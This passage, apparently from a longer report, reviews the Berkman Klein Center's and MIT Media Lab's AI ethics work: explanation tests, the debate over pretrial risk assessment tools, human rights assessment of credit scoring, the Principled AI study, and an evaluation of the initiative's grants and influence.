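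The same test can check an explanation that the lender offers. Write f(x) for the system's decision on application x, and e(x) for the decision under a simpler rule given as the explanation. The explanation is faithful near x if

e(x′) = f(x′) for applications x′ that differ only slightly from x.

The lender might say it approves anyone like this applicant who earns at least $48,000. This rule predicts four of the five decisions in the table but fails when the postal code changes, so the explanation is incomplete. A regulator can count such failures, so it could require faithful explanations in a set share of cases, or only in certain kinds of cases.

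The postal code may be a proxy for race. The unchanged result in the race row does not rule this out, because the system may not use race as an input. To check, the lender would need applicants' race so it could test whether other items lead the system to treat racial groups differently. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore wanted the law to let companies collect data on protected traits, but only for testing.

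None of these tests requires the code, but someone must run the system again on altered inputs. Loomis would have learned much more from having COMPAS score him again with different answers than from checking his recorded ones. A government can reserve the right to such reruns when it buys a tool, which is another reason to start with the contract. However, trade secrets would be less safe than the paper implies. If a tool simply adds up points, anyone who can change one answer at a time can work out how many points each answer is worth.

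The method works best when the important terms are known in advance. To test whether gender affected a system that takes in photographs, a tester would need a second face identical to the first except for gender. If a dispute is about age and nobody recorded age, there may be no way to find which other inputs acted as proxies for it. The company also has to store the inputs to each decision, which human decision-makers do to some extent without being asked.

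### Other ways to hold a system to account

Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggested using statistical evidence or mathematical proof where explanations are too burdensome or impossible. Statistical evidence can show that a lender approves more men than women when other factors are equal, even if no single refusal looks suspicious, but it cannot show whether a particular refusal was wrong. Mathematical proof can guarantee that a system follows a fixed procedure, as with encryption or some ways of counting votes, but few real decisions are defined precisely enough for this.

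The group recommended that, for now, the law require explanations for AI decisions wherever it would require them for human ones. A lender that would have to explain a refusal made by a person should also have to explain one made by software. A stricter rule might lead companies to choose systems that are easier to explain but make more mistakes. The group acknowledged that it had little data on what explanations would cost.

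In 2017 the authors read Europe's new data protection law as requiring explanations only in very limited situations, but European law has since gone further. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to automated credit assessments can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also gives a right to explanation for some decisions made with high-risk systems. As of 2026 the United States has no such general federal right, although lenders must give reasons for refusing credit.

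### Is prediction the right purpose?

*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) argued that the debate over bias and accuracy had neglected the purpose of risk assessment. A court can have a fair contract and a good explanation for a tool that still does the wrong job. Four of the five authors were at the Media Lab, and the fifth, Jonathan Zittrain, was at the center. None was a clinic lawyer. The initiative's fund supported the work.

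They object that the tools rest on correlations, which most developers find using regression, a statistical method. A factor can help predict an outcome without causing it. Suppose heavy policing of a neighborhood leads to more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment will then predict arrest, and a court might send defendants to a program to change their attitudes. The program would not reduce arrests, because the heavy policing would continue.

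Barabas and colleagues wanted courts to use data to find out what lowers risk. The best method is a randomized trial, in which people are randomly assigned a service or a form of supervision. They cited a trial in Philadelphia in which light supervision of low-risk offenders worked better than intensive supervision. Machine learning could suggest ideas to test, but a trial would be needed to show whether they worked. They considered even bail an intervention, and cited research finding that high bail, which often leads to detention, increases reoffending in the long run.

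This is a strong argument about what courts should study, but it does not help a judge decide today whether the next defendant goes home, and the law requires the judge to consider the risk. Trials also take time and raise ethical problems when a defendant's liberty is at stake. The facts used to identify helpful support, such as unemployment, are often the same proxy variables that worried the researchers who wrote to the Massachusetts legislature.

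In its 2018 review, the clinic's group admitted that its four-step approach mostly suggested "relatively subtle tweaks" to existing practice, and it quoted the Media Lab paper with approval. It thought that a government should decide what it wants from a tool before buying one. Unlike the Media Lab paper, it allowed that the government might want prediction.

### The 2019 statement against pretrial tools

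By the summer of 2019, some of the researchers had given up on repairing pretrial tools. On June 30, an early version of a statement that the Berkman Klein Center publicized in July went to an Illinois court commission with 18 signatures. Four of the signers, Barabas, Dinakar, Ito and Zittrain, had also signed the Massachusetts letter of November 2017. The clinic's main participants, Bavitz, Kortz and Hessekiel, did not sign the early version. The list later grew to 27, but the center's announcement names only Zittrain and Martha Minow, another of its directors, so it is unclear whether any of the three joined later.

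The signers' first complaint was that tools measure the wrong things. The legal question is whether a person will flee or seriously harm someone, but many tools count any missed hearing or any arrest. A Colorado tool counted new filings for traffic stops as a risk to public safety. The signers also wrote that the records are distorted because police and courts treat Black and Latino people more harshly for the same conduct.

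Their most concrete evidence came from the data behind the PSA, in which 92 percent of the people flagged for violence were not arrested for a violent crime before trial, compared with 98 percent of those without a flag. If 100 of 1,000 released defendants were flagged (an invented share), eight of the flagged people and 18 of the other 900 would be arrested for violence. A judge who jailed everyone with a flag would hold 92 people unnecessarily to prevent eight arrests, and would release the 18 others who would be arrested. Predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence would be right for 974 people, compared with 890 for the flag.

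*The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools* (2019), a New York Times piece by some of the people who wrote the statement, made the same argument, calling the tools "virtually useless" for identifying who will commit violence if released.

### The case for the tools

Two days after the op-ed, Desmarais and colleagues replied that the tools estimate relative risk. The PSA figures support this, since people with a flag were four times as likely to be arrested for violence as people without one. But their chance of such an arrest was still only 8 percent, compared with 2 percent for people without a flag. That difference could justify more attention to a defendant, but it is a weak reason for jail. The rearrest rate among flagged people also varies by place. The Appeal reported that in Cook County, Illinois, fewer than 1 percent of released people were rearrested for a violent crime, even among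 those the tool had flagged.

The three defenders also corrected the statement's claim that most risk tools are proprietary. Most of the widely used pretrial tools publish their scoring rules. The defenders' answer on biased data was less complete. They noted that the PSA counts convictions, not arrests, but the statement had criticized conviction records too. They also conceded that most studies test the tools against new arrests, and proposed testing them against other outcomes.

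Defenders of pretrial risk assessment tools mainly argued that a judge without a tool still looks at criminal history, does so in a hurry, and can see the defendant's race. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) developed this argument in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, after the Pretrial Justice Institute, once a leading supporter of the tools, called for their abolition in 2020. The article grew out of an open letter to the institute. Gina Vincent, one of the experts who had addressed the Massachusetts bail commission, endorsed the letter. The article cited decades of research in which statistical predictions were more accurate than unaided human judgment. It also argued that showing a tool worsens racial disparities requires comparing decisions made with and without it, and that critics had not done so.

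That is the right comparison, and it also limits what the defenders can claim. They cited several studies in which detention fell when judges used the scores. In other places release rates did not rise, and the defenders wrote that this was often because judges were unwilling to release people regardless of the score.

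## Human rights, AI principles and the initiative's results, 2018 to 2026

In the center report *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights*, Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring AI's effect on human rights by comparing decisions made with and without it. Desmarais and colleagues called for the same kind of comparison three years later. Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues pointed out that AI always enters an institution that already helps some people and harms others. Researchers who ignore this may blame AI for injustices, or credit it with successes, that predate it.

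Three of the five authors, Hannah Hilligoss, Vivek Krishnamurthy and Christopher Bavitz, were on the clinic's team. The center published the report with sponsorship from the Government of Canada. Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the initiative in 2022, nevertheless listed the report among the center's projects under the initiative.

### Comparing AI with what it replaces

Raso and colleagues used "human rights" to mean legal commitments, chiefly the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the two main treaties that elaborate on it, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Much of the AI debate in 2018 was about ethics, but Raso and colleagues saw an advantage in human rights because governments had already agreed on them and had courts and other bodies to apply them.

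Their method starts with a baseline of how a field such as lending already affects people's rights and whether people can get a wrong decision corrected. The researcher then asks what changes when the field starts using AI. If fewer violations occur than before, the effect of AI is positive, even if some violations remain.

Suppose a lender's old method wrongly refuses 200 creditworthy people, and an AI system wrongly refuses 150, including 30 whom the old method would have accepted (invented numbers). Wrongful refusals fall by 50 overall, with 80 people better off and 30 worse off. Raso and colleagues recognized that AI can help some people and harm others in this way, but their two steps include no rule for weighing the 80 against the 30. That omission matters most when the 30 come mainly from one minority.

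The authors applied the method to six uses of AI:

- risk assessment in criminal justice
- credit scoring
- medical diagnosis
- moderation of online content
- recruitment and hiring
- the grading of essays

They left out self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which other researchers had studied more thoroughly. They worked from published material because companies keep much of their AI secret, and they took no measurements of their own. Their conclusions are therefore inferences about likely effects.

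The results for risk assessment tools were mixed. Low-risk defendants might spend less time in jail, and the authors cited a New York City study that estimated machine learning could reduce the number of people held before trial by 40 percent with no increase in crime. But they could not tell whether the tools would help or harm minorities overall, and they expected secret or inscrutable tools to make it harder to get a fair hearing.

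### Credit scores, from baseline to verdict

Raso and colleagues applied the method to credit scoring. They reported that 90 percent of American lenders used FICO scores, which draw on a person's record of borrowing and repayment. People with a short record, or "thin file", may get a misleading score or none. These people are often immigrants, young adults or members of minorities. The scores also counted mortgage payments but not rent, and businesses had more reason to report a missed payment than an on-time one.

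AI lenders use much more information. ZestFinance considered over 3,000 variables, including whether an applicant typed in capital letters. Lenddo looked at social media, location and phone records. This lets a lender assess someone who has never had a loan, but the lender can also judge that person by who they associate with.

| Rights affected | Under traditional scores | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
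| Work, education and an adequate standard of living | People with thin files struggle to borrow for a business or a degree | Positive, because more low-risk people can borrow |
| Equality | Thin files are more common among marginalized groups | Mixed, because new data may help these groups, but having friends in poor neighborhoods may count against them |
| Expression and association | No effect identified | Negative, because people may avoid opinions or friends that could lower their scores |
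| Privacy | Not examined in detail | Negative, because lenders collect far more personal data |

The positive verdict depends largely on the lenders' own figures. Lenddo said it had approved 15 percent more applicants and reduced defaults by 12 percent, and ZestFinance reported a default rate less than half the industry average. Raso and colleagues noted that these results might not be accurate or apply elsewhere. Even if the results are accurate and apply more widely, a lower default rate mainly shows that the lender is choosing borrowers well, not how many of the new borrowers came from groups that traditional scores had excluded.

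The evidence on association has a different weakness. In 2009 American Express lowered a Black businessman's credit limit because other customers of shops he had used had poor repayment records. This was guilt by association, but it happened years before the report, and the report does not show that a system like Lenddo's was responsible, so by the report's own method the case may belong in the baseline.

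Correcting errors could also become harder. Americans had a legal right to dispute mistakes in a credit report, but the authors found no equivalent right to dispute wrong data that a lender's algorithm drew from thousands of other sources. They recommended that companies look for such risks in advance, following the United Nations' guidelines for business, and that governments provide remedies when prevention fails.

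### Thirty-six sets of AI principles

By early 2018 companies, governments and advocacy groups were publishing so many statements of AI principles that Jessica Fjeld of the clinic had trouble telling how similar they were. She wanted a yardstick, she said in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020). The clinic launched the resulting project, according to the center's *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project* (2019). In June 2019 the Cyberlaw Clinic (2019) released a draft chart for comment and promised a full paper that summer. The center published the paper, *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, by Fjeld, Nele Achten and three colleagues, in January 2020.

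The team compared 36 prominent documents from organizations of various kinds and regions, including Google, the Chinese company Tencent and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They chose the documents for variety, so the set is not a random sample. They identified 47 principles and grouped them into eight themes. A document counted toward a theme if it contained at least one of the theme's principles.

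| Theme | Share of the 36 documents | Example of a principle |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 100% | Preventing bias |
| Privacy | 97% | Consent to the use of data |
| Accountability | 97% | A way to appeal a decision |
| Transparency and explainability | 94% | Telling people when they are dealing with an AI |
| Safety and security | 81% | Resistance to attack |
| Professional responsibility | 78% | Considering long-term effects |
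| Human control of technology | 69% | Human review of automated decisions |
| Promotion of human values | 69% | Using AI to benefit society |

Twenty-three of the documents mentioned human rights, but only five used them as their overall framework, as Raso and colleagues had recommended.

The counting rule makes agreement look broader than it is. A document that calls only for consent and one that includes a right to erase data both count toward privacy. Two documents might also both call for fair risk scores but use different definitions of fairness, such as the two that Chouldechova showed usually conflict. The team counted both the OECD's principles and those that the G20 group of large economies drew from them, so the documents were not all independent.

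The percentages also do not measure what anyone did. Fjeld and colleagues warned of a wide gap between stating such principles and achieving them. Google's 2018 principles, which were in the sample, ruled out AI for weapons, but Google dropped that promise in February 2025.

Other reviews found less agreement or used different categories. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena examined 84 documents and found no principle common to all of them. Fairness appeared in 68 and privacy in only 47. In 2023 Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues compared 200 documents in *Worldwide AI ethics* and sorted their contents into 17 principles. The figures in the center's paper therefore depend on its sample and categories. Its broader finding, that a handful of themes recur in most such documents, is better supported.

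VentureBeat described the paper as an attempt to find consensus among many ethical frameworks. It attributed the work to the center and identified Fjeld as the clinic's assistant director, which fairly describes how the center and the clinic were connected.

### AI and the arts

The clinic's work on AI and the arts was closer to ordinary legal practice. According to the clinic, its lawyers advised clients on using creative works to train machines and on whether anyone owns what a machine produces, and helped structure business deals. Separately, metaLAB, a Harvard arts and research group that the Berkman Klein Center lists among its community's related projects, ran the initiative's exhibitions. It produced ten projects on AI and art and staged more than 45 exhibitions in 11 countries.

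### What the initiative paid for

In August 2021, as the money was running out, the Miami Foundation hired the research firm Caribou Digital to evaluate the initiative. Etulain and colleagues found that the initiative had awarded $23,325,884 to 39 grantees for 42 projects. The center received $8.3 million over three years and the Media Lab $6.2 million over two, together 62 percent of the total.

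The initiative gave another $8.1 million in 29 grants to organizations that its director and the two anchor institutions found through their own networks. The only open call, a 2019 competition on AI and the news, awarded $750,000. Universities received 80 percent of the initiative's total funding, and only six grantees were outside the United States. The evaluators thought the initiative could have done more to include other institutions and regions.

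The evaluators credited the grantees with over 250 publications, but that count is a poor measure of research. Their list of 256 items includes videos of conference talks and dozens of *Seattle Times* articles, including one about a pizza-making machine. It also lists the center's paper on explanation twice and includes an *Atlantic* article from October 2016, before the fund existed. Their separate list of 21 products includes the center's database of risk tools, which was apparently unfinished.

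In a random sample of 45 academic works, the evaluators found that a third had at least 100 citations and 31 percent had five or fewer.

### Claims of influence

Ten grantees, about one in four, linked their work to a specific change in policy or business practice. Fourteen gave examples of informing officials or companies. Seven, which had received a total of $1.4 million, reported only their publications or prototypes.

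The best-supported claims have evidence from sources other than the grantee. Amazon publicly credited research at the Oxford Internet Institute for a bias test in its software for building AI systems. The ACLU of Massachusetts used its grant to hire a lawyer for a campaign against government face surveillance, and at least seven towns and cities in the state banned the practice. The grant paid for someone who worked directly on the bans, though other groups also campaign on such issues.

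Other claims are much weaker. The evaluators counted the change to the Massachusetts bail bill among the initiative's results, relying on reports from the center and the Media Lab and an interview with Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's former director. But Brownsberger's account of the negotiations gives other reasons for the change.

The center also reported that its guidance to an OECD expert group "resulted in" AI principles that 42 countries adopted. The evaluators cite a center report from January 2019 for this claim, but the countries didn't adopt the principles until May of that year. The report may show that the center advised the group, but it cannot show that this advice produced the final text, which a large group of experts and then governments had to agree on.

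The evaluation's design made such claims hard to test. Etulain and colleagues reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them grantees' own reports, and interviewed 30 people, 25 of them from grantee organizations. Only two interviewees were outsiders who knew the initiative. The evaluators also sent a survey to 37 grantees, and eight replied.

The initiative began without a written theory of change setting out how the grants were supposed to produce results and how to recognize success, and the evaluators reconstructed one afterward. They had no comparison group, and they acknowledged that grantees had mostly offered examples of influence without measuring it. The evaluation could overstate that influence, because grantees had reasons to describe their work favorably, or understate it, because confidentiality agreements may have kept some from reporting changes at technology companies.

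The evaluation is more convincing when it reports disappointments, because neither the donors nor the grantees had much reason to invent them. The center and the Media Lab had promised a "common roof" for people working on AI ethics. They ran the Assembly program together, but the evaluators found that the initiative's structure and incentives "did not result in sustained collaboration" between them. No one organized regular contact among the other grantees either.

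### Ito's resignation and the dispute over "ethical AI"

Ito resigned from the Media Lab and MIT on September 7, 2019, a day after *The New Yorker* reported that the lab had concealed the extent of its fundraising ties to Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender. Ito also left the board of the Knight Foundation, one of the initiative's donors. The Media Lab's annual grants had covered 2017 and 2018, and there is no evidence that the resignation ended the initiative's funding.

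That December, Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the Media Lab, published *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) in *The Intercept*. Ochigame argued that technology companies could accept voluntary principles and mild regulation, and that talk of ethical AI, which Ito had championed, helped them avoid legal restrictions or bans. The main example was the use of pretrial risk assessment tools. The Partnership on AI, an industry-founded group to which the Media Lab belonged, had published minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly. Ochigame and colleagues at the lab had concluded that courts should not use the tools to decide whom to jail.

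The criticism fits parts of the initiative. The Massachusetts letter of November 2017, which both Ito and Bavitz signed, set conditions for using risk tools but did not reject them. Access Now, one of the grantees, left the Partnership on AI in 2020 because it had not seen the group change its member companies' attitudes. Most of the initiative's money came from two donors who made their fortunes in technology. But the initiative also paid for the ACLU's campaign to ban face surveillance, the kind of restriction that Ochigame thought ethical AI was meant to prevent.

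Elettra Bietti, then a doctoral student at Harvard Law School, replied to this criticism in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She agreed that companies use the language of ethics to avoid regulation. But she thought some critics made a similar mistake by treating ethics as only public relations, when moral philosophy can also help people judge laws and policies. This is a good defense of ethics as a subject, but it does not answer Ochigame's specific charges about the Media Lab and the Partnership.

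Saslow and Lorenz (2019) had raised another objection that September in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, arguing that the focus on ethical AI failed to address problems such as privacy and discrimination. They turned to human rights instead. A year earlier, the center's own human rights report had argued more mildly that human rights should be added to the discussion of ethics.

### What continued after the grants

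Several projects outlasted their grants, often by moving to a larger institution. Their status in 2022, according to Etulain and colleagues, was as follows.

| Project | Status in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning | Had grown from a small workshop into a separate annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery |
| Assembly | Part of the center's Institute for Rebooting Social Media |
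| CivilServant, which studied online behavior | Renamed the Citizens and Technology Lab, at Cornell University |
| Data Nutrition Project, which labels datasets | Continuing with a part-time team |
| DigiChina, which translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy | Had moved from the think tank New America to Stanford University |
| The Markup, a news outlet covering technology | Had raised $25 million by the end of its grant |
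| Tattle, an Indian fact-checking project | Had become an organization with full-time staff |

The conference has probably had the widest reach. One of its organizers told the evaluators that it had helped make AI ethics a legitimate subject in technical fields that had not taken it seriously. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, took over The Markup in 2024 but kept it publishing. The AI ethics courses that the center and the Media Lab had taught no longer seemed to be offered in 2022.

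The clinic never depended on the initiative to exist. In 2026 the practice page on its website still listed advice on AI ethics, on software that courts use for bail and sentencing, and on intellectual property. The page is undated and still mentions the fund's support, so much of it was probably written during the initiative. It also names no clients or cases, so it gives little idea of which AI matters the clinic handled in 2025 and 2026.
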